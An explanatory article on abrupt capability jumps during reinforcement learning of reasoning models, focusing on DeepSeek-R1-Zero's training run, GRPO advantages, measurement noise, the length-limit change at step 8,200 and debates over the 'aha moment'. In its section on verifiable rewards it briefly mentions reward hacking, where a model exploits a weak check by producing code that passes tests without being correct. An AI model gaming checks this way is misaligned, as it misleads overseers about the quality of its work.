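# Capability jumps during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

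## How does reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks work?

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is a stage in training large language models. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or coding exercises, and the training procedure adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write out their work at length before they answer. Researchers have reported abrupt changes in some runs, such as a jump in accuracy after a flat stretch, longer answers, or the model starting to re-evaluate its own steps. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in 2025. A central question is whether engineers can predict these changes from measurements taken during training or only detect them once they happen.

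### From a base model to a checkable reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given the start of a text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling one token after another from these probabilities produces a complete answer, called a rollout when this happens during training. The part of a rollout before the final answer is the reasoning trace. Because sampling is random, the model answers the same question differently on different attempts. A few attempts may be right even when most are wrong, and reinforcement learning relies on this variation.

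Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks needs a way to decide which attempts are right. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to imitate their preferences, and its scores guide the training. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, kept the objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier can be a unit test, an answer matcher or a theorem prover (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). A fixed program has no learned preferences for the model to exploit, but the model can still exploit a weak check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of code that passes its tests without being correct.

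*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with simple reward rules on 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and a large collection of programming tasks. A mathematics answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training set leaves out proofs because a program cannot easily judge them. The model also earned a format reward, weighted equally with the reward for correct answers, for placing its reasoning between designated tags. A reward curve (average reward plotted against training steps or computing power) can therefore climb because the model has learned the tags, even if its mathematics has not improved. The curve also need not start at zero, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

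Answer matching goes wrong when the same quantity can be written in many ways. To avoid this, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rewrote the 17,000 problems for *DAPO*, an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, so that every answer is an integer. For a problem whose original answer was 11 − 2√6, they specified the form k − m√n and changed the answer to k + m + n, which is 19.

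### One training step

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, describes a loop in which the system draws a batch of questions, generates a group of answers to each, scores every answer, converts the scores into advantages and updates the model. An advantage measures how much better or worse an answer did than expected. Each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of 512 answers, or rollouts.

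Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before 2024, gets the expectation from a separate value model, which it trains to predict how well an answer will turn out. The value model is typically about as large as the language model being trained, and it has to make a prediction at every token, although the score arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and uses the group's average score as the expectation instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026), which still used GRPO, this change roughly halves training memory and computation.

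For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of 16 in which 4 answers are correct. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer therefore scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group. If only one answer of the 16 had been correct, it would have scored +3.87 and the rest −0.26, so a rare success pulls harder on the model than a common one. Yu and colleagues award −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, which makes no difference here, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale.

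The update then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. When only the final answer earns a score, as here, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer, so the update also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct answer.

Clipping and a drift penalty keep the updates small. Clipping compares each token's new probability with its probability under the model that generated the answers. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction of the update, the training objective no longer rewards moving it further. Yu and colleagues point out that this restrains unlikely tokens most. With the usual band of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before clipping applies, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unlimited because its ceiling of 1.08 is above the maximum possible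 probability. They widened the upper side to 0.28 to give unusual continuations more room. The drift penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy. Guo and colleagues used a light penalty for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, while Yu and colleagues removed the penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO with pass/fail rewards raises the probability of success above that of the reference model. The proof does not show whether the improvement in a real training run is gradual or sudden.

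### Groups that teach nothing

If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) lists this among the main limitations of the method, since the compute used to sample the answers is wasted.

Much depends on the first successes. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then contains at least one correct answer about 15% of the time. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the figure falls to 1.6%. With 32 such questions per step, the model then gets, on average, about one group it can learn from every two steps.

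Questions also stop contributing to training once the model always answers them correctly. Yu and colleagues observed that the share of questions with 16 correct answers out of 16 kept growing during training, which left fewer useful questions in each batch. They therefore kept sampling until the batch contained only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. This filter was the last in a series of changes to plain GRPO, which scored 30% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and it raised the score from 42% to 50%. Because they tested the changes cumulatively, the eight-point gain is the filter's effect when added to the other changes, not its effect alone.

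### What engineers measure during a run

Several quantities take almost no extra work to record because the rollouts already exist, while others need extra sampling on separate problems. The intervals below describe common practice, but teams differ.

| Quantity | What it measures | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Average score of the rollouts in a step | Every step |
| Reward spread | How far scores differ within a group, and the share of groups with identical scores | Every step |
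| Response length | Average number of tokens per rollout | Every step |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens | Every step |
| Held-out accuracy | Share of correct answers on problems outside the training set | At intervals, often tens or hundreds of steps |
| pass@k | Share of problems solved at least once in k attempts | Occasionally, on saved copies of the model |
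| Word counts | Frequency of words such as "wait" or "verify" in the traces | Often afterwards, from saved traces |

Training reward is the most immediate of these measures, but it is an unreliable guide to ability. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on the training questions often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out ones, which they attributed to overfitting. They give no figure for the correlation. With a filter such as theirs, the average reward over the remaining groups also no longer equals the model's accuracy on the training questions.

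Held-out accuracy is closer to what people mean by ability, but it is noisy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points. With one attempt per problem, random sampling alone gives the score a standard deviation of about nine points if the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise. Yu and colleagues repeated the test 32 times at each evaluation. Guo and colleagues specify 64 answers per AIME problem, which reduces the standard deviation from nine points to about one. They call the average pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy.

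The more general measure, pass@k, separates what a model can do at least occasionally from what it does reliably. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in standard use. For each problem they draw n answers, more than k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over problems. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 50 of 200 answers to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. For Codex, an early code-writing model, Chen and colleagues reported success on 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes two conditions on the formula: the answers must be independent draws from the model, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. The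 measure also assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer afterwards. In RLVR the verifier does so, which makes pass@k with k equal to the group size a fair picture of what the training has to work with.

Length and entropy describe how the model behaves, whether or not it succeeds. Swift, another training toolkit, logs the shortest, longest and average response lengths, and the share of responses that hit the length limit. That share matters because a truncated answer usually fails the check even if its reasoning was sound. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probabilities become more even. Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly in their first runs, until the answers in some groups were nearly identical. Very high entropy coincided with gibberish and repetition.

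Counts of particular words are the least standardised of these measurements. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues merged three experts' suggestions into a list of ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The list also contains "but" and "however", which are common in text that involves no checking. The counts also rise with the length of the trace unless they are calculated per thousand tokens.

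### Jumps and leading signals

A jump is a large change in a score or behaviour within a small share of a run's steps. There is no standard threshold for "large" or "small". The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps, so a change that took 100 steps would have occupied about 1% of the training. A plateau is a stretch in which the score hardly changes.

How sharp a jump looks depends partly on how often accuracy is measured and what it is plotted against. If engineers test held-out accuracy every 500 steps, a rise that took 400 steps can appear as a single leap between two points. Longer responses take more computing power to generate, so if responses get longer during a run, later steps use more computing power than early ones. A rise late in such a run looks more gradual when plotted against computing power than against steps.

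Suppose held-out accuracy jumps at step 5,000. A measurement that shifted clearly at step 4,000 is a leading signal with a lead time of 1,000 steps, provided an engineer could have recognized it as a warning at the time. Response length that climbs at step 5,000 changes with the jump and confirms it. A count of "wait" that rises only at step 6,000 lags the jump. The timing of the same measurement relative to the jump can differ between runs. The main risk is picking out a signal in hindsight, because among a dozen logged curves at least one will usually have fluctuated before any given event. That curve may fluctuate just as much in runs where no jump follows, and in those runs it would be a false alarm.

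*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found that in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, a signal from inside the network gave warning of an emerging capability about 15% of training ahead. Loss curves, which show the model's prediction error over time, could rank the runs but gave no advance warning. The paper does not claim that the result carries over to the largest models.

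A developer who wants to test for a dangerous ability, or restrict access to it, before a model has it needs a signal that appears before the ability does. A measurement that changes at the same time as the ability shows only that the model already has it. The signal must also come early enough for the developer to notice it, run the tests and decide whether to stop training.

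## What happened during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum length of a response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the model's accuracy and response length both jumped. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2026, says the jump came "as a result". It is therefore hard to tell how much of the run's best-documented jump would have happened without the change.

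The run began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had trained this base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, September 2025). Developers often fine-tune a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero to see what reinforcement learning would do by itself. The prompt told the model to reason first and answer afterwards, and the developers deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to follow a particular strategy. The run produced about 5.3 million answers, 512 per step. It took 512 processors about 198 hours, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000.

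### How accuracy rose

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, equivalent to going from about 5 correct answers to about 23 on a 30-problem exam. This is an average gain of 0.6 percentage points per 100 steps. For the accuracy curve, the developers averaged 16 answers per problem, which leaves random variation of up to about two points in each test. A ten-point difference between neighbouring tests would clearly exceed this noise, but a three-point difference would not.

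The developers also tracked accuracy on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems rated from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. The model had little left to learn on the easy problems after the early steps, while its accuracy on the hard ones improved much more.

| MATH level | Accuracy during the run |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Quickly reached 90–95%, then stayed stable |
| 4 | Rose from about 78% to 95% |
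| 5 | Rose from about 55% to 90% |

Level 1 contains only 43 of the 500 problems, so its final accuracy of 95–97% leaves just one or two unsolved, and small differences between the easy levels mean little. The ceiling matters more when looking for jumps, because once a model solves nearly all the problems at a level, its score there cannot jump further even if its ability does. An average over all 500 problems would also have understated how much the model was still improving on the hardest ones.

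### How a length limit can hide ability

An answer cut off at the maximum length usually earns no point, even if its reasoning is sound. The score therefore measures whether the model can solve the problem within the limit, which is harder than solving it with no limit.

Suppose a model gets a hard problem right in 60% of the attempts that it finishes, but 30% of its attempts run into the limit. Its measured accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If a higher limit reduces the share of unfinished attempts to 5%, measured accuracy rises to 57%. The score has gained 15 points although the model is exactly the same. (The example assumes that long attempts are right as often as short ones. On hard problems they may be wrong more often, which would make the gain smaller.)

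Average length can jump in the same way. If a tenth of all answers stop at 32,768 tokens and would otherwise have run to 50,000, lifting the limit adds about 1,700 tokens to the average at once.

The limit also affects what the model learns. For example, a group of 16 answers to one question might contain 8 that are short and correct, 4 that are short and wrong, and 4 that would reach the correct result after 40,000 tokens. Under the old limit, only the 8 short correct answers get a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each long answer gets an advantage of −1. The update makes every token in those long answers less likely, including any "wait" that introduced a useful check. Under the new limit, 12 answers are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each long answer then gets an advantage of +0.58, and the update makes its tokens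 more likely. The example leaves out the format reward, which an unfinished answer would also lose because it lacks the closing tags.

Both effects would make accuracy and length rise after step 8,200, but at different speeds. Ability that the old limit had hidden becomes visible in the first batch of answers after the change, before the model has learned anything new. The reversal of rewards takes effect through updates, so it builds up over many steps. The developers place the jump at step 8,200 itself, which fits the immediate effect better. However, on a curve that spans more than 10,000 steps, a rise that took 100 steps would also look almost vertical.

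The cause of the jump in AIME accuracy also depends on which token limit applied to the AIME tests during the run. For its final benchmark results, DeepSeek capped all answers at 32,768 tokens, which was also the training limit until step 8,200. If the tests during training used that cap, the maximum length of a test answer did not change at that step, and the jump would have to come from learning. If the tests followed the training limit, the higher limit could have produced part or all of the jump without any learning.

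The most useful number here would be the share of training answers that hit the length limit just before step 8,200. The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives the two limits but not this share. Average length is a poor substitute, because an average of several thousand tokens could mean that almost no answers were truncated or that many were truncated on the hardest problems.

### The gradual rise in reflective words

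The developers counted how often ten reflective words appeared during the run. The total rose five- to sevenfold, an increase they describe as gradual. Longer answers may explain part of the rise, since R1-Zero went from writing hundreds of tokens per answer to writing thousands. For example, if an answer grows from 500 tokens with 5 reflective words to 5,000 tokens with 30, the count rises sixfold, but the rate per thousand tokens falls from 10 to 6.

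The choice of words also matters. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the R1 models reason, lists "alternatively" and "wait" as common signs that the model is reconsidering, but the developers' list does not include "alternatively". A total can also hide a sudden change in one word, because "but" and "however" are so common that a rare word could become many times more frequent and barely affect the sum.

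For this reason the developers also plotted "wait" separately, and its history was much less smooth.

| Training step | What the developers report |
|---|---|
| Early training | "Wait" is nearly absent |
| 4,000 to 7,000 | "Wait" appears occasionally |
| After 8,000 | "Wait" spikes |
| 8,200 | The length limit doubles, and accuracy and response length jump |
| 10,400 | The run ends |

The DeepSeek-R1 paper concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages of training. The timing fits that conclusion, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a higher limit on answer length produced longer answers, which contained more uses of "wait".

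### Can the rise in "wait" be separated from the length change?

The published description is too imprecise to establish the order of events, because "after step 8,000" could mean step 8,050 or step 8,250. The length change could not have started the rise in "wait" if that rise was already clear by step 8,100, but it is an obvious candidate if the rise began at step 8,200 or later. The developers also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which on an even schedule puts one replacement at step 8,000. That replacement is unlikely to explain the spike, since there had already been 19 others.

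Counting "wait" per thousand tokens would help to separate more frequent use of the word from longer answers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate in OLMo-3, a language model released with intermediate versions. During one reinforcement learning run, the rate rose from 4.9 to 17.0 per thousand tokens by step 1,900 and ended at 12.4. Longer answers alone cannot explain an increase in the rate, so reinforcement learning can make a model use "wait" more often per token, at least when the base model already uses the word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already used it to some extent. An increase in R1-Zero's rate is therefore plausible, but this evidence does not show whether the increase would have come at the same time, or been as large, under the old limit.

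Even if the model wrote "wait" at a higher rate, the length change could still have contributed. Under the old limit, training discouraged answers that ran too long, and answers with several rounds of checking are more likely to do so. Once those answers could finish and earn a reward, training may have encouraged both the checking and the words that introduce it. The model would then have learned to write "wait" more often because of the new limit.

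The occasional uses of "wait" between steps 4,000 and 7,000 came 1,200 to 4,200 steps before the jump, so they may have been an early signal, but they would have been hard to use as a warning at the time. "Wait" stands out from the other nine words on the list partly because its curve turned out to be striking. An engineer at step 5,000 would have seen a rare word appear now and then, with no way to know that it mattered more than "retry" or "verify". DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced the word, so occasional use would not have been surprising.

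The timing of the jump also depended on when the developers decided to double the limit, which no one could have predicted from a word count at step 5,000. At most, the count could have been a sign that the model was starting to reason in a way that needs longer answers. If the developers raised the limit because many answers were running into it, the share of truncated answers was a better warning sign. A high share would have meant that raising the limit was likely to raise the score.

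Other training runs give little support for treating "wait" as a general sign of coming improvement. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that started from base models that rarely used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens in 17 of the 18 runs.

### The "aha moment"

The most famous evidence from the run is a single transcript. The model was solving a problem that asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared the equation twice and arrived at

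$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$$

After a gap in the published excerpt, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem step by step.

The equation before the interruption is correct. It factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and only one root satisfies the original equation, which gives the answer (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The model did not get that far in the excerpt. After the "aha moment" it went back to the original equation and repeated its first steps, squaring both sides and proposing to square them again. The excerpt stops there. The model may have corrected an error in the part that the developers left out, but the visible text contains neither an error nor a new idea.

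The developers write only that the transcript came from an intermediate version of the model. Since "wait" was nearly absent early on, three uses in a row suggest that the transcript came from a later checkpoint. That checkpoint could be from the period of occasional use or from after the spike, so the transcript cannot show whether this behaviour came before the jump.

The wording may also be unusual for R1-Zero. The model writes "I" twice in the transcript, but the developers note that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which they trained afterwards with additional stages, uses "I" more often. A single transcript can show that R1-Zero sometimes interrupted itself in this way, but not how often this happened or whether it helped.

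### What DeepSeek disclosed, and when

The first version of the paper, which DeepSeek published in January 2025, reports that R1-Zero's AIME accuracy improved steadily from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also describes accuracy as "jumping" between these figures, but this refers to the gain over the whole run, not to a sudden change within it.

The first version's account of the run does not mention a change in the length limit. The developers wrote that the growth in thinking time was "not the result of external adjustments" but an intrinsic development within the model. That may be a fair description of the first 8,200 steps, but it does not fit the later jump in length, which the revised paper attributes to a change the developers made.

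By September 2025 the reported AIME score had risen to 77.9%, according to Nature Asia's press release for the journal version. The 6.9-point increase equals about two AIME problems. If the January score came from a checkpoint before step 8,200, the higher limit and the last 2,200 steps could account for the increase.

Another result in the first version suggests that the model already had much of the necessary ability. When the developers sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. So the model could already produce the right answer to most of the problems it sometimes got wrong. Later training could have raised the accuracy of single answers by making those right answers more frequent, without enabling the model to solve any new problem.

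The later versions also disclose more about the training data. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* still described the sources of R1-Zero's training data as unknown. The revised paper lists the types of problems and the number of each. The developers add in the Nature supplement that the base model had seen a significant amount of reasoning text before reinforcement learning began, and that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. This exposure makes it harder to assume that a phrase in R1-Zero's traces was new to the model.

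DeepSeek made some of these changes in response to peer reviewers, toning down language that made the model sound human and adding technical details, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that it was still premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside DeepSeek's models (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*).

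### What one run can show

The evidence about step 8,200 comes from a single run. Chance affects which answers a model samples and therefore which ones it learns from. If DeepSeek had repeated the training with a different random seed, "wait" might have spiked 1,000 steps earlier, or not at all. One run is enough to show that this training method can take DeepSeek-V3-Base from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, but not to estimate how reliably a rise in "wait" comes before a jump or how often it is a false alarm.

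DeepSeek released the finished model, so outsiders can count words in its answers. But to find out what changed first around step 8,200, they would need measurements from every step, or saved copies of the model from shortly before and after the change.

A controlled test would start from a copy of the model saved just before step 8,200. Researchers would train several copies with the old length limit and several with the new one, and record the share of truncated answers and the rate of "wait" at every step. If "wait" rose just as sharply under the old limit, the length change could not be the cause. The last 2,200 steps are 21% of the run, so training each copy would cost roughly $43,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price, and probably more because answers late in the run are longer.

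DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, for more than 10,000 steps, and its reported settings for that run include only one length limit, 32,768 tokens. The model reached 47.0% on AIME. It would be a poor comparison for the "wait" spike, though, because it started from a different base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Kou and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team trained from that same base model, and found "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, even though its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 10.8% to 91.4%. The starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. If "wait" also stayed rare in DeepSeek's smaller run, the base model could be the reason, rather than the fixed length limit.

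## Did training create the self-reflection, and does it help?

Many base models already show self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. Within days of R1-Zero's release, several teams ran the same kind of training on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and reported that self-reflection had emerged. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what such models write at "epoch 0", before the first update.

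### What base models write before training

The researchers tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3 families on 500 questions from the MATH training set, spread evenly over the five difficulty levels. Each model received either R1-Zero's prompt or a shorter one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, whichever it followed better. They sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures (the temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens), for a total of 40,000 responses per model. They then listed the phrases that signalled reflection and checked them by hand, leaving out "wait" because it often appears without reflection.

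| Base model | Reflective phrases found |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math | "rethink", "recheck", "try again", "let's correct it", "verify the steps again" |
| Rho-Math-7B | "recheck", "re-evaluate", "check again", "try again" |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | "let's try again", "let's think again" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None |

The Qwen2.5 models used such phrases most, and most open attempts to reproduce R1-Zero start from Qwen2.5. Reflection seen in one of these runs may therefore have already been present in the base model.

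The pilot study did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero. The same group tested it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, using 500 MATH questions and R1-Zero's prompt. Of the models they tested, it was the least likely to answer a question given without a prompt template, which suggests that it was close to a pure text predictor. It still produced what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then correctly gave the number of elements in the first n rows as (n + 1)!/(2!(n − 1)!), which equals n(n + 1)/2.

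How much reflection researchers find depends on how they count it. For the later paper, the group searched for 15 terms such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again", and also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini judge each response. Neither method was reliable by itself. The keyword search flagged a response containing "increase k and check again", which is a step in a procedure, not a second thought. The search can also miss real cases, since the quoted Pascal's triangle passage contains none of the 15 terms. "Think again" appeared often in Llama models this time, although the pilot study had found nothing in Llama-3.1-8B.

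Counting questions instead of responses also makes reflection look much more common than it is in a single answer. The group marked a question as reflective if at least one of its eight responses contained reflection. If 2% of responses contain reflection, about 15% of questions will qualify (1 − 0.98⁸).

Much of this early reflection was what Liu and colleagues call superficial, meaning it did not lead to a better solution. They found four patterns in Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the model confirmed a correct answer, corrected a wrong one, turned a correct answer into a wrong one, or kept rechecking without ever reaching an answer. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflective phrases appeared in incorrect responses. But that model solves only 33% of MATH-500 with the same prompt, so about two-thirds of the phrases would appear in incorrect responses even if reflection had nothing to do with correctness.

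### Present is not the same as common

These findings rule out the idea that reinforcement learning taught DeepSeek-V3-Base to reflect from nothing, but training may still have had a large effect by making reflection more common. A behaviour that appears in one response out of 200 has almost no effect on a model's average score, but it could change the score a great deal if it appeared in half of all responses.

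A behaviour too rare to affect the score much can still be common enough for training to reinforce. With R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, a behaviour that appears in 1 of every 200 rollouts would occur two or three times per step, which is enough for training to reinforce it if it increases the reward. Training can't directly reinforce a behaviour that the model never samples. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that "wait" generally stayed rare when the base model hardly used it.

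R1-Zero does reflect more often than its base model, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, but longer answers may again account for part of the increase. The average correct response to the same MATH questions grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero. If a 621-character response had a 5% chance of containing a reflective phrase, a response eight times as long would have a 34% chance at the same rate of reflection per character.

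### Does starting behaviour predict the outcome?

If training mostly amplifies existing behaviors, the amount of reflection in a base model might predict how much it will improve. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, they can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with PPO. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy improved. It finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama.

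The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to help count four behaviours: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up an approach that fails), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into parts) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. It also showed more of this behaviour than Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model, which rarely backtracked.

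Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone could not show that the behaviours mattered. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's behaviour before reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments, they primed it by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours. In another, they continued its general training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text.

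| Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | About 30% |
| Primed with solutions showing all four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| Primed with the same behaviours but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |
| Primed with empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | 30–35% |
| Mathematical text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
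| Mathematical text with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement |

The wrong solutions are the most informative control. They gave Llama no correct answers to copy, so copying cannot explain its improvement. The placeholder text shows that longer responses alone were not enough either.

Countdown suits this hypothesis unusually well, though, because a player mostly has to try combinations and discard those that miss the target. During training, the model primed with all four behaviours backtracked and verified more but used subgoal setting and backward chaining much less. Other tasks might favour a different mix of behaviours.

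A lack of mathematical knowledge could also explain Llama's weak start. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports experiments on the same Llama-3.2-3B, trained with a variant of GRPO. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.4% to 10.0% without extra preparation, from 18.4% to 38.0% after further training on mathematical web text, and from 0.6% to 50.0% after training on mathematics questions with answers. The model with the lowest starting score finished highest, so accuracy before the run was a poor guide to accuracy after it. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment supports the behaviours as the explanation, because text with few of them but a similar amount of mathematics helped little. But that text was only 8.3 million tokens, and a larger amount might have helped without the behaviours.

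Developers can act on the result without knowing which explanation is right. Before reinforcement learning starts, for instance, the *SkillFactory* method teaches a model behaviours such as verification, using rearranged samples of the model's own output and no stronger teacher.

### A measurement before the run and a curve inside it

Measuring a model's backtracking rate before training only requires sampling some answers, and the rate could help a developer choose a base model or guess which of several runs will improve the most. But it is a single number for the whole run, so it cannot be used to predict when changes will happen. Nothing in Qwen's starting behaviour indicated that a change would come at step 30 rather than step 130.

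A metric recorded during training could predict a later rise in accuracy, but in Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen run, verification and backtracking increased at the same time as accuracy. These behaviors may explain the improvement, but they did not precede it.

The two kinds of signal also need different tests. Researchers need many runs from different base models to find out whether starting behaviour predicts success, and the comparison between untreated models here has only two. They need closely spaced measurements within each run, and some runs without a jump, to find out whether a curve gives warning. A measurement can pass one test and fail the other, as loss curves did in the small transformers mentioned earlier.

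### Why comparing answers is misleading

Simply comparing answers with and without reflection can be badly misleading about whether reflection helps if models reflect more on hard problems. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard problems, and answers with reflection are more often correct in both groups.

| Problems | Correct with reflection | Correct without reflection |
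|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All | 275 of 700 (39%) | 890 of 1,300 (68%) |

In the bottom row, reflection seems to cut accuracy by 29 points, only because most of the reflective answers belong to hard problems.

Real models show this pattern. In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs with four ordinary instruction-following models of the same sizes, using Countdown and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. For each sentence, they measured whether the model was more likely to open with a human-sounding word such as "wait" or a working word such as "calculate". Both groups shifted towards the human-sounding words as the puzzles got harder, and the R1-trained models shifted more sharply.

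The R1-trained models were also less likely to mix languages or reason in circles on hard puzzles, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to their reflective style. The comparison cannot establish that, because the two groups of models differ in all of their fine-tuning, not just in how often they write "wait". They are also finished models, so the study does not show what changes during a training run.

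*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* controls for question difficulty by comparing responses to the same question. It takes the MATH questions for which at least one of eight R1-Zero responses contained reflection, samples 100 more responses to each, and compares the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of the cases, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

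This does not show that reflection is useless. R1-Zero gets many MATH questions right every time, so responses with and without reflection tie at 100% on those questions. A tie counts as "not higher", so the result could be the same even if reflection helped on most of the questions R1-Zero sometimes gets wrong. The comparison for a single question is also noisy. If only 10 of the 100 responses contain reflection and 5 of those 10 are correct, chance alone would typically shift that group's accuracy by about 16 percentage points either way.

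### A test across training checkpoints

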